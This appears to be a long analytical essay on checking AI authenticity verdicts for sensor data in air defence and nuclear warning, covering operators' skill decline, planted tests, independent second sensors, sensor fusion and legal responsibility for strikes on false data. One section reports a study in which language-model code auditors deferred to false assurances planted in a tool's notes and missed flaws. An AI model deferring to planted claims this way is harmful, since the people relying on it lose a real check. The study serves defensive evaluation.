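| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the organisation stops all routine practice. When the checker fails, the staff detect 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people without special training would detect. Retraining starts at once and closes most of the gap within ten periods.

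This can happen even when the organisation is careful and chooses the right checker. In this illustration, it bears the full harm from missed errors, and over the long run it misses 8.8% of errors with the strongest checker, compared with 15.0% with the weakest. An organisation that bore only 30% of the harm would keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, it would detect 23% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 50%.

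The long-run average is accurate only if errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. But an enemy could disable the checker and send false data immediately afterwards, and Gan and Gan point out that a strategic attacker would choose this moment. An air-defence unit should therefore care more about the 21.5% than about the 8.8%.

Gan and Gan also show why a plan to retrain people after a failure is not enough. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to take effect. To still have the required skill in the last period before it does, they must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37, times that level. They would need a smaller margin if training were already under way or if they regained skill by checking manually during the failure.

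Alternatively, the organisation could set a minimum, such as requiring that staff always be able to detect half of the errors without the checker. In the illustration, this does not raise the organisation's costs with the two weaker checkers, but raises them by about 15% with the strongest. With a minimum, nobody has to estimate how often the checker will fail, which is hard when an enemy may cause the failure.

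### How far the model applies

The percentages come from a simulation with invented parameters, so they show that this kind of decline is possible but not how large it would be in a real control room.

The result also assumes that people contribute evidence while the checker is working. Gan and Gan acknowledge that if people served only as a backup, a more accurate checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable. The air-defence officer, who can't see the radar echoes and adds little to the software's analysis, may be only a backup in this sense. A checker that broke down less often could still weaken the case for practice, because the backup would be needed less.

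Some tools might even make skill more valuable, for example by showing an expert which part of a recording to examine. In the model, skill and the checker can also reinforce each other when the detection rate is low and the false-alarm rate the organisation tolerates is below about 2.3%.

Perhaps the model's most important limitation for authenticity checks is that it assumes failures are visible. In the model, everyone knows when the checker has stopped, so people take over. But if an enemy finds a new kind of fake that the checker passes, the screen still shows "authentic" and nobody takes over. Gan and Gan suggest looking for such silent failures by regularly scoring the checker on fresh cases.

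### Evidence that unaided performance declines

The closest real-world observation comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After several medical centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, the share of procedures without AI in which doctors found at least one fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

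The study cannot establish that the fall of about a fifth reflected declining skill, though that would be a serious loss. It compared procedures before and after the AI was introduced, without randomly assigning doctors to use it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have made less effort when the AI was off. Nobody knew how many patients had adenomas, so the study measured how often doctors found any, but not what share they missed. The study is a good reason to take the model seriously, but weak evidence about the size of the effect, particularly outside medicine.

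Research on pilots supports the same conclusion. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach to landing and found that recent practice predicted performance better than total flight experience. This study was also observational, and pilots who enjoy flying by hand may both practise more and be better at it. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. If that holds more widely, it is a problem for authenticity checks, which depend mostly on noticing and interpreting contradictions.

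### Practice floors

Some regulators require a minimum amount of recent practice. In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep active status. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can return. Licensed operators also take an annual operating test and practise responding to specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft during the previous 90 days.

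Rules like these are easy to enforce, but an air-defence officer could work seven shifts in a quarter without once judging a track unaided. A better minimum would require officers to judge a certain number of tracks with the AI's verdict hidden, then see the correct answers. Gan and Gan propose basing the minimum on the share of errors that people must be able to detect, not on hours.

Encouraging practice without recording it is even weaker. The US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often, but government auditors found in 2016 that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. The US armed forces may be at an earlier stage. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the retention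 of "essential warfighter skills".

### Planted test cases

An organisation can test its operators by planting known fakes among genuine data and counting how many fakes they find. Gan and Gan recommend testing people both with and without the software, and recording how often they reject genuine data as well as how often they miss fakes, since someone who rejects everything would find every fake. If people using the software do worse than would be predicted from their results without it and the software's own results, they may be deferring to it too much, or they and the software may be relying on the same evidence.

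Planted cases can also improve performance. In the 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped volunteers keep finding targets when targets became rare again. An officer could do a session like this at the start of a shift.

A useful test needs a lot of cases, though. With 100 fake and 100 genuine cases, a team that detects half of all fakes on average could easily detect between about 40% and 60% of those in the test. At five minutes per case, that test would take one person nearly 17 hours. Pooling results across a unit makes more sense than judging individuals, but even then a small decline from one month to the next would be hard to see.

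Someone also has to build the test, and experts cited in Royal Australian Air Force study material warn that the Pentagon lacks the staff, testing infrastructure and evaluation processes to verify AI systems independently. Testers can plant only the kinds of fake they have thought of, so a good score does not show that people would notice a new kind. In a live command post, a planted track could provoke a real launch, or an officer could dismiss a real attack as a test. It seems safer to run these tests in a simulator or on a separate screen, even if people are more alert there than usual.

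### When the queue exceeds capacity

If verdicts arrive faster than people can check them, an organisation can slow or stop the actions that depend on them. In the grid control room, the software could hold back any non-urgent switching order until someone has examined the readings behind it. With one controller, at most 12 such orders an hour would go ahead. The limit makes the shortage of staff visible to managers, who can then hire more people or decide openly that some orders do not need a check.

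A milder option is to accept more false alarms for a while. In Gan and Gan's illustration, raising the strongest checker's false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases its detection rate at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no improvement in skill. But with 40 mostly genuine readings an hour, it would also produce about six more false alarms an hour. If each took five minutes to resolve, they would take half the controller's time.

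Halting launches when the queue of checks is full is safe only if the air-defence unit can safely wait. An enemy who knows about this rule could fill the queue with false tracks just before a raid. The unit should therefore write a separate rule for each action before anyone is under pressure. It could alert crews without a check but require one before an order to fire, unless the aircraft is so close that waiting would be worse than firing without a check.

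### The September 2026 hearing and the case for speed

Witnesses warned Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough, and their concern went beyond weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Oliverio reports that critics also worry about software that only identifies and recommends targets. Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the coverage, reports that it is becoming hard to establish whether an operator made a meaningful judgement about a target before a strike. According to the summary, the growing problem is whether the operator has enough time, information and authority to make a real choice.

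Authority should be added to the four parts of checking capacity. Checking is useless if an officer who finds good evidence that a track is false has no power to stop the launch. The summary's list also leaves out skill. A lack of skill is harder to notice because an unskilled reviewer can approve a target as quickly as a skilled one.

The hearing was probably the one described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. That page lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, but none representing the armed forces. Most of the arguments for speed come from people other than these witnesses.

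Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command quoted by ABC 17 News, says AI means commanders have to observe, decide and act much faster. In war, the side that does this faster has an advantage. Joseph Votel, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for policy attention to autonomous weapons but concedes that there is a serious case for autonomy in military systems, because no human team can match AI's speed and scale.

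A person can make a decision without being able to check the information behind it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered critics by telling senators that "humans make decisions" (NBC Palm Springs, *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies*, 2026), which may be true but does not address the witnesses' concern. *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) similarly argues that human control cannot be reduced to "who clicks last".

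The case for speed is strongest when delay could kill people, as with a missile that will land in minutes, and much weaker when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. A bill introduced in the House in July 2026 makes a similar distinction. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI for the first five years, but would exempt missile defence. The exemption is understandable, but it means the air-defence officer could not count on this rule for time to check.

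For slower decisions, speed and checking may conflict less than they seem to. Suppose software cuts the time to prepare a target from an hour to five minutes. A commander could spend another ten minutes checking the target and still finish 45 minutes sooner. But if the headquarters uses the time saved to approve four times as many targets, its staff will be as short of time as the controller with 40 verdicts an hour.

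## Independent confirmation from a second kind of sensor

An operator who cannot test the AI's verdict directly can sometimes compare it with another source. The air-defence officer can check a camera picture in seconds without knowing anything about radar pulses. How much this helps depends on whether the camera could be wrong for the same reason as the radar.

An independent channel is a source of evidence that would not fail for the same reason as the first. If a fake has got past the radar software, for example, that should make it no more likely to get past the other channel. Independent channels still usually agree, because both are usually right, so frequent agreement does not show that one depends on the other.

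Mere repetition, such as running the same software on the same echoes again, fails this test. Other checks fall somewhere in between:

| Second check on a radar track | What it shares with the first | What could fool both |
|---|---|---|
| The same software, run again | Everything | Any fake that passed the first time |
| A different AI model with the same echoes | The echoes, and perhaps the training data | A copied pulse with no detectable flaws |
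| A second radar at another site | The type of sensor, and perhaps the network | Transmitters that send matching false echoes to both radars |
| A camera | Perhaps the network and the display | A real decoy aircraft, or an intruder who controls the network |

Whether two sensors are independent depends on the attack as well as the equipment. The camera and the radar are independent if the enemy copies radar pulses, but not if an intruder can alter everything on the officer's screen.

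### The arithmetic of shared causes

If two channels each pass 5% of false data and their errors are independent, both will pass 5% of 5% of it, or 1 fake in 400.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that affects both. If *m* is the share of false data that each channel passes and *β* is the share of those failures with a common cause, then

share that both pass = ((1 − *β*)*m*)² + *βm*

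If *m* is 5% and *β* is 10%, the separate failures coincide about 0.2% of the time and the shared cause adds 0.5%. The two channels therefore pass about 0.7% of false data, nearly three times as much as independent channels would.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls this way of splitting failures the beta factor model in a risk assessment handbook. The model assumes that a shared cause makes every channel fail at once. Nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models now, but the NRC considers this one useful when information about shared failures is scarce, as it usually is for false sensor data.

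The shared cause also limits how much extra channels can help. A third channel of the same kind would reduce the joint figure from 0.7% to 0.51%, and adding more could not bring it below 0.5%. With only two channels, reducing *β* from 10% to 2% would lower the joint figure to 0.34%, almost as much of an improvement as halving both channels' error rates.

A second channel helps the officer even if it is not fully independent of the first. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1 in 5, one pass left a 1.2% chance that a track was false. A second pass from an equally accurate channel reduces this to 0.06% if the channels are independent and to 0.18% with the shared cause, both well below that example's 1% threshold for firing.

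However, these figures assume that the enemy's fakes resemble those in the trials. If an enemy found an attack that always fooled both channels and used it for only a tenth of its fakes, the chance that a doubly confirmed track was false would rise to 2.6%. That is higher than the trials had suggested for a track after a single pass.

Shared causes of failure are also hard to find by testing. In a trial with 100 fakes, the most likely number to pass both channels is zero, whether or not the channels share a cause. With 1,000 fakes, testers would expect two or three to pass both channels if the channels are independent, and about seven if they share a cause. Testers should also trace each channel's power, network, software and training data to find anything that both use.

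### Infrared satellites and radar

The best-known example of independent confirmation is dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming a missile warning with two physically different kinds of sensor. Hart and Goldwater (1980) told the US Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, while radars on the ground track the missile as a solid object.

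Few things imitate both the heat and the radar track of a missile launch. Sunlight on clouds can register as heat on a satellite's sensor, but it does not produce a missile's radar track. An old rocket body falling out of orbit produces a radar echo without the heat of a launch. In October 1979, a US radar detected such an object and generated a false launch report.

Confirmation takes time, though. An intercontinental missile needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The satellites should detect it shortly after launch, but early-warning radars detect it several minutes later, when it comes within their view. Petrov had to judge his satellite warning during a similar gap between satellite and radar detection. A missile from a submarine may leave much less time.

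The two kinds of sensor are also independent only while their data stay separate. Early on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

The display showed a message from NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command, which analysed sensor data and sent the results to other command posts. A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment was randomly replacing zeros in the missile counts with twos. More sensors would not have made the message more reliable, because the fault was in the equipment that sent it.

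But the command posts also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, and those displays showed no missiles. Staff also noticed that the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts. Within minutes they concluded the warning was false. The same fault caused another false warning three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the first one.

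Afterwards, duty officers at Strategic Air Command were told to compare NORAD's message with the direct data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. Previously, they had alerted crews on any indication of an attack. NORAD also added a display so that its own staff could see what it was sending to the other posts, which they had not been able to do before.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US government's auditors, describes another failure downstream of the sensors. In November 1979, someone accidentally fed simulated attack data into NORAD's live computers, which showed a mass raid. NORAD built a separate test facility to prevent this from happening again.

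The auditors wrote that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", but Senators Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June incidents had not brought the country close to nuclear war. Their account is more detailed and shows staff using independent data successfully. But the senators also doubted whether the same staff could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of erroneous data. An enemy could send obviously fake data first, so that operators would still be looking for a fault when the real missiles appeared.

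### The Strategic Command instruction of 2011

A US Strategic Command instruction from September 2011 shows how the armed forces turned these principles into procedures. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018, and its director Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines it in detail. The instruction divides warning into three steps:

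1. Detection means identifying an event, such as a missile launch, against background noise like the aurora, solar glare or interference.
2. Discrimination means analysing details such as the event's location and direction to decide whether it threatens US interests.
3. Notification means sending the results to command centres.

A good fake could satisfy all three definitions that Hayes quotes. It would resemble a launch, appear to threaten the United States, and reach the command centre without any transmission error. None of the definitions mentions deliberate deception, so an authenticity check has to rely heavily on a second kind of sensor.

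A second sensor's failure to detect a missile is evidence against a warning only if the sensor could have detected it. The instruction rates infrared and radar systems by how much of a threat area they cover. Green means at least 75%, so a system rated green may leave up to a quarter of the area uncovered. Suppose that a radar detects 95% of the real missiles within its coverage and almost never reports one that isn't there. If the satellites report a launch and the radar detects nothing, the odds that the warning is false increase by a factor of 20, provided the missile should have been within the radar's coverage. If an operator knows only that the radar covers 75% of the area, the odds increase by a factor of about 3.5. A display should therefore show whether the radar covers the relevant area and detects nothing, or doesn't cover it.

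Two other safeguards in the instruction are less independent than they might seem. For theatre warning (warning of attacks on forces in a particular region), the highest coverage rating requires two infrared satellites to view the same area from different angles, known as "stereo" coverage. The second angle helps locate a missile and could expose a reflection visible from only one side, but a large fire would look hot to both satellites.

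The other safeguard is "two-action release", which requires an operator to take two separate actions before sending a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. This prevents accidental reports but does little to prevent mistaken ones, because the same person is acting on the same data. In a crisis or war, a site commander may reduce the requirement to one action.

The instruction sets different standards for strategic and theatre warning. Strategic warning, which alerts national leaders to a possible nuclear attack, must be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". For theatre warning, the instruction explicitly allows more false reports, because short-range missiles arrive quickly and speed matters more than certainty. It confusingly calls this less certain warning "assured".

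This difference makes sense, because theatre warning mainly helps people take shelter or protect their forces, which does little harm if the report is false. But theatre warnings also support attacks and missile defence. An officer who fires in response to a report meant to send people to shelter is using it for a purpose that requires stronger evidence.

Strategic and theatre warning also share satellites and ground stations, so a fault or intrusion could affect both. If a national command centre receives a strategic warning and a theatre report of the same launch, both may come from the same satellite.

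Hayes argues that the repeated demand for "unambiguous" information is often misleading, "if not delusional", because real information is usually imperfect. This criticism seems fair, since the instruction states elsewhere that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Specifying how certain a warning must be for each decision would be more useful.

Hayes also notes that the instruction may have been superseded and that the military has probably replaced some of the equipment and procedures, but he thinks the main design is still relevant. A more recent paper, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), is consistent with his view. It reports that the United States triggers an alert only when at least two different and independent sensor systems detect a potential threat, though this probably refers to a higher level of alert than the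 first report from a satellite. The paper relies on public sources because much of the system is classified.

Dual phenomenology is harder to apply in the air-defence officer's case, because aircraft and cruise missiles give off much less heat than a ballistic missile and a satellite may not detect them. The officer needs a different second source, such as a camera, that is available within four minutes.

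### Fusing sensors into one verdict

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate. It can be more accurate than checking each sensor separately because it uses evidence too weak to count by itself.

One way to measure the strength of a sensor's evidence is by how many times more likely its reading would be with a real missile than without one. If the sensors are independent, the software can multiply these ratios. Two faint signals with a ratio of 6 each give a combined ratio of 36, which is fairly strong evidence.

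Suppose the software reports an attack whenever the combined ratio exceeds 30. Very different situations can then produce the same report:

| Situation | Infrared | Radar | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors have moderate evidence of a missile | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Infrared evidence is strong and the radar is not working | 36 | 1 | 36 |
| Infrared evidence is very strong and the radar contradicts it | 120 | 0.3 | 36 |

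A second sensor has confirmed the warning only in the first row. If the screen shows just the combined result, the operator cannot tell these situations apart. An attacker who could fool only the satellites might make the false infrared signal strong enough to outweigh the radar.

Designers can limit this by capping how much one sensor contributes. With a cap of 20, the combined ratio would fall to 20 in the second row and 6 in the third, so neither would trigger a report. Such a cap is harder to verify in a neural network, which may combine the data in a more complicated way.

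Richter and Tom (2026) worry in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that China may rely on fused verdicts for nuclear warning. China has both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could practise dual phenomenology. But Richter and Tom think it probably lacks this safeguard, because Chinese experts seem more interested in fast reactions and technical solutions to false alarms.

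Richter and Tom draw part of their evidence from a group of technical papers. Researchers linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang tried to detect ballistic missiles faster and more automatically by fusing data. In other papers, military-affiliated authors used AI-assisted models to combine data from several sensors into a single output. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI. The writers of those texts worried mainly about missing real attacks, while US analysts were more concerned about false alarms.

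This is suggestive but weak evidence about how China would decide to launch, because engineers publish papers about algorithms while the rules for using nuclear weapons are secret. American experts are also enthusiastic about fusion. Saltini and colleagues expect US strategic warning to use AI-driven fusion, and they say so in the same document that describes the two-sensor requirement. So an interest in fusion does not show that a country has given up separate confirmation.

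Richter and Tom largely acknowledge this. They say it is difficult to assess with high confidence whether China has such a requirement, and that fusing data does not rule one out. They would see evidence for one in fused results that play only an advisory role, separate assessments for each type of sensor, or political leaders discussing false alarms more. They have found little of this so far, though they cite a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper that used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation.

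The case for sensor fusion is strong. Fusion can reduce the effect of noise in one sensor, keep working when a sensor fails, and detect a threat sooner. Saltini and colleagues expect it to reduce false alarms and speed up confirmation. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate, which would make a mistaken launch less likely.

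A strict rule that two sensors must agree can also fail dangerously, because an enemy can destroy one of them. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* includes a March 2026 report that Iran had apparently destroyed a missile-defence radar in Jordan and may have hit two more in the United Arab Emirates. If a launch officer could never act without radar confirmation, an enemy could prevent any response by attacking the radars first. Fusion software could continue with the remaining sensors, but its verdict would no longer have independent confirmation.

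However, there are few examples of real nuclear attacks to train the software on. Messmer warns that a system trained on other crises could miss or misinterpret signals in a nuclear one. A fused verdict could therefore look most authoritative in a nuclear crisis, even though it would have the least evidence behind it there.

A command centre can use both fusion and separate confirmation. It could use the fused estimate to find threats early and put crews on alert, while showing what each sensor detected and requiring two of them to agree before an irreversible action. It would also need a rule, written in advance, for what to do if one sensor is lost.

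### Whether a second AI model counts

Another AI model is often the easiest second check to add, but if it receives the same false radar echoes, it can only catch mistakes in how the first model interpreted them. If the echoes contain no trace of the forgery, adding more models will not make it detectable from those echoes.

Even when the evidence is there, different models may overlook it for the same reason. A similar problem arose before modern AI in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the majority answer is used. Knight and Leveson explain in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that the method improves reliability only if programs developed independently also fail independently.

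Large language models often do not make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of benchmarks. Random choice among three wrong options would produce 33% agreement. Agreement was slightly higher between models from the same company and rose with accuracy, so replacing both models with more accurate ones may not make them more independent.

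*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time on a legal benchmark, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not be used to identify which one.

These figures do not directly measure the risk for authenticity verdicts. A verdict has only two possible answers, so two models that are wrong about the same data always give the same answer. The risk therefore depends on how often both are wrong about the same data. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses the term "false agreement" for cases where two models accept the same false claim, and says that its frequency depends on each model's error rate and on how much their mistakes overlap. The beta factor calculation uses the same reasoning.

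A second model may become even less independent if it is given the first one's verdict. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* with language models that looked for security flaws in computer code. The study did not involve sensors, but it addressed the similar question of whether an AI model checks another tool's output.

Liu and Gao used 916 pairs of functions (short sections of a program). Each pair had one version with a known flaw and one with the flaw repaired. The models received notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes were true, some described a missing safety check as present, and others described an existing check as missing. The researchers ran 16,572 audits in total, with 11 model configurations from four companies.

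False assurances did more damage than false alarms. Compared with true notes about the same parts of the code, false assurances lowered the models' detection rate for flawed functions by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. One DeepSeek model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in 28%.

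When Liu and Gao asked that model to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So the main problem seems to be that it often accepted an assurance without checking. Another model, which flagged most functions as flawed, was barely affected by either kind of false note.

If the pattern carried over to sensors, a second AI would be least likely to question the first one's most dangerous mistake, which is accepting fake data as authentic. But the comparison has limits. The models in the study could see the code that disproved each false note, whereas a good sensor fake may leave no evidence to find. On the other hand, a detector that receives only radar echoes cannot defer to the first AI's verdict, because that verdict is not part of its input.

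Liu and Gao also tested ways to reduce deference. Telling a model to treat assurances as claims to verify worked well at first, but the improvement was much smaller and not statistically significant on new code. A separate step that checked each claim and showed the model which ones were wrong worked better. It raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate from 54% to 66% in a test on new code with false assurances. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could have been chance.

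Letting a model reach its own verdict before seeing the notes, and then reconsider, gave little protection against false assurances. It therefore seems safer for the officer's software never to show the second model the first one's verdict. Each model should judge separately, preferably using a different sensor, and the screen should show both results. The officer needs to see any disagreement, because a third model that settled it automatically would leave the officer with only one verdict.

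## Responsibility for approving action on false data

Suppose the air-defence officer fires at a track marked "authentic", the track turns out to be spoofed, and the missile hits a nearby airliner. An inquiry would have to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the verdict, whether the officer is to blame, and whether the organisation is. The answers can differ. If the air force told its officers that it had tested the detector thoroughly, but had tested it only on old kinds of fake, nobody had the evidence needed to make reliance reasonable, but the officer is not to blame for believing the air force.

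| What happened before the officer fired | Was reliance reasonable? | Is the officer to blame? | Is the organisation to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera also showed an aircraft, because a new kind of attack had fooled both | Yes | No | Only if it should have expected the attack |
| The officer had time to look at the camera but didn't | No | Yes | Partly, if it rewarded speed over accuracy |
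| The officer saw empty sky on the camera but trusted the software | No | Probably | Partly, if it punished people for overruling the software |
| The officer had three seconds per track and orders to approve whatever the software passed | No | Mostly not | Yes |

### The argument for excusing an operator who could not check

The last row depends on an argument that many people find obvious:

- B1. People are to blame for a mistake only if they could reasonably have been expected to avoid it.
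- B2. An operator can avoid acting on false data that the software has passed only by checking the verdict.
- B3. This operator could not check the verdict.
- Therefore, this operator is not to blame.

B1 is hard to reject, but "could have avoided it" has to include earlier choices. An officer who skipped the briefing on the detector's weaknesses may later be unable to recognise fake sensor data, and is responsible for that inability.

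B2 is the weakest premise. An officer who can't check a verdict may still be able to alert the crews without firing, or ask a superior. If 1 in 5 threatening tracks is false and a mistaken launch is 99 times as bad as a missed one, firing on a single pass isn't worth the risk, and an officer could be to blame for firing even if not for missing the fake. However, nobody can expect an officer to work this out in four minutes, so most of the blame would belong to whoever should have written the rule for firing.

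B3 is simply false for an operator who skipped an available check.

### Negligence and the skipped check

Jovchevski and colleagues link weak automation bias, in which a person follows a cue without consulting available contrary evidence, to negligence. The operator meant no harm but should have known better, given the available evidence and the duties of the job. They consider this failure culpable in high-stakes work because it exposes other people to a risk the operator could have avoided.

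How much care an operator owes depends on the burden of checking. A well-known test from US accident law treats people as careless if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If firing on a false track is 99 times as bad as failing to fire on a genuine one, checking the camera, the second check in the earlier example, removes about 85% of the expected loss from firing on a track the AI has passed. If checking takes five seconds and the officer has a minute to spare, skipping it is negligent.

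Skipping the camera check would be negligent even if fog had prevented the camera from exposing the false track. In that case, though, the negligence did not cause the airliner's loss, and an inquiry might reasonably impose a lighter penalty. The inquiry should also consider officers who skip the check when the track is genuine, since they are just as careless but go unnoticed.

### Following the software despite contrary evidence

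Strong automation bias, in which the operator knows of the contrary evidence and follows the cue anyway, isn't negligence in this sense, because the officer did look. Jovchevski and colleagues object to it on other grounds. The purpose of keeping a person in a life-and-death decision is to have someone who can justify it with reasons about the case itself. An officer who explains, "I saw the empty sky, but the software is usually right," has given a reason about the software, which Jovchevski and colleagues argue is not enough by itself. They consider the resulting error more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous weapon, apparently because it defeats the purpose of having a person there.

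This seems too strict if it means that the software's record can never outweigh contrary evidence. In the earlier example, the software passed the track and the camera then rejected it, which left a 19% chance that the track was false. The track was still probably genuine, largely because the software is usually right, so an officer would have been right to alert the crews despite the empty sky, but not to fire. The officer should be able to explain why the evidence was good enough for the action taken, and can cite the software's record in doing so. Jovchevski and colleagues do accept that deference can be rational, for instance when a system greatly outperforms people at a task they cannot verify.

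They also argue that strong bias can undermine autonomy, meaning that people no longer act on their own judgement. In one of their examples, a radiologist sees that a lung nodule has irregular edges, knows that the patient has a long history of smoking, and concludes that the nodule is probably not benign. The radiologist then acts against this belief, discharging the patient because the software marked the nodule benign. They admit that the argument does not cover a radiologist who is unsure and sincerely trusts the software more. In that case, they look for a different sign of trouble, which is trust that does not fall however often the software proves wrong.

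If the argument succeeds, the less a decision is the officer's own, the less sense it makes to blame the officer for it. Another version of the argument is that people stop seeing themselves as legitimate decision-makers because their employers make it hard to disagree and give them few chances to practise judging for themselves.

### The commander who set the pace

When an officer has three seconds per track, B3 is true, but often only because of a commander's decisions. The commander cannot use the same excuse as the officer, because the commander may have had months to read the test results, hire more staff or require a check before firing.

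Commanders can have excuses too. If 20 real aircraft are approaching at once, the enemy has set the pace, and a commander who insisted on checking every track might lose the city. If a commander's superiors refused to provide more staff, they can share the blame. An inquiry should therefore find out whether the pace was forced on the unit or chosen, and whether anyone compared the harm from waiting with the harm from mistakes. It should also ask whether officers reported that they could not keep up, because someone who approves unchecked tracks for months without objecting may bear a little of the blame.

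Organisations can discourage checks even when they don't dictate how fast people work. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on NarxCare, software that guides US doctors' decisions about prescribing certain drugs. Doctors who depart from its recommendations risk a reputation as "overprescribers" and could lose their licences. A doctor who follows a recommendation they doubt may do so to protect their career. The people who designed those penalties share responsibility for the result.

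An inquiry can blame one person without reducing the blame on another. An officer who ignored the camera is just as careless whether or not the commander also ran the unit badly.

### The duty to verify targets

The main legal rule, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty, but lawyers widely regard this duty as customary law, which binds all states. A separate clause of the article, on fighting in the air, requires "all reasonable precautions", so an officer firing at an aircraft may have a slightly less strict duty.

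"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), the legal scholar Natali Gbele explains that what is feasible depends on the information, time and technical means available, so there is no fixed list of checks. Commanders who attack from a distance usually have to rely on intelligence from others, but must still assess its reliability. Gbele also cites a report for the international tribunal on the former Yugoslavia, which concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets.

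Further checks may still be feasible after software has verified that sensor data are authentic. For example, an officer who has time can glance at a camera. Verification may also leave open whether the target can lawfully be attacked, since an authentic radar echo can come from an airliner.

If there is no time for further checks, most of the verification has to happen before the attack. Gbele argues that the duty includes assessing the AI itself, and that having a person present is not enough if opaque or poorly validated software produced the information. This is a sensible extension of the rule about intelligence from others, but a field commander can't validate a neural network. A more realistic duty would be to ask whether independent testers have tried the current version against the kinds of fake data the enemy is likely to use, and to restrict the AI's use if they haven't.

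The duty to take feasible precautions can also be a reason to use detection software. If a detector catches fakes that people miss and is ready to use, using it is a feasible precaution, and a commander who switched it off because of a few false alarms might breach the duty.

The harder legal problem arises when the attacker created the shortage of time. Völkerrechtsblog cites reports that US and Israeli forces struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war against Iran, or about one every three minutes. At that rate, a thorough check just before each strike may well have been impossible. But if comparing a fixed target with a recent satellite image takes half an hour, checking 2,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 analysts. Since the attackers chose when to start the war, they could probably have done this beforehand for buildings that had been on their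 lists for years. It seems wrong to excuse an armed force from a precaution that was unfeasible only because it chose to hurry.

### What lawyers have concluded about Minab

The strike on the school in Minab, which US officers reportedly targeted using outdated data, is the best recent test case for the duty to verify. Three published analyses largely agree that the United States probably breached that duty.

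Just Security finds the use of years-old data hard to reconcile with the "everything feasible" standard when the target was a fixed building and ordinary satellite images showed its civilian use. Völkerrechtsblog adds that the military could presumably have identified the school from public sources, as journalists did. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo describes serious failures to take precautions.

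Just Security treats the attack on a civilian building as a separate breach, because the target must actually be military. The more lenient US position requires only a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful. Whether that belief was reasonable still depends on how well the officers checked.

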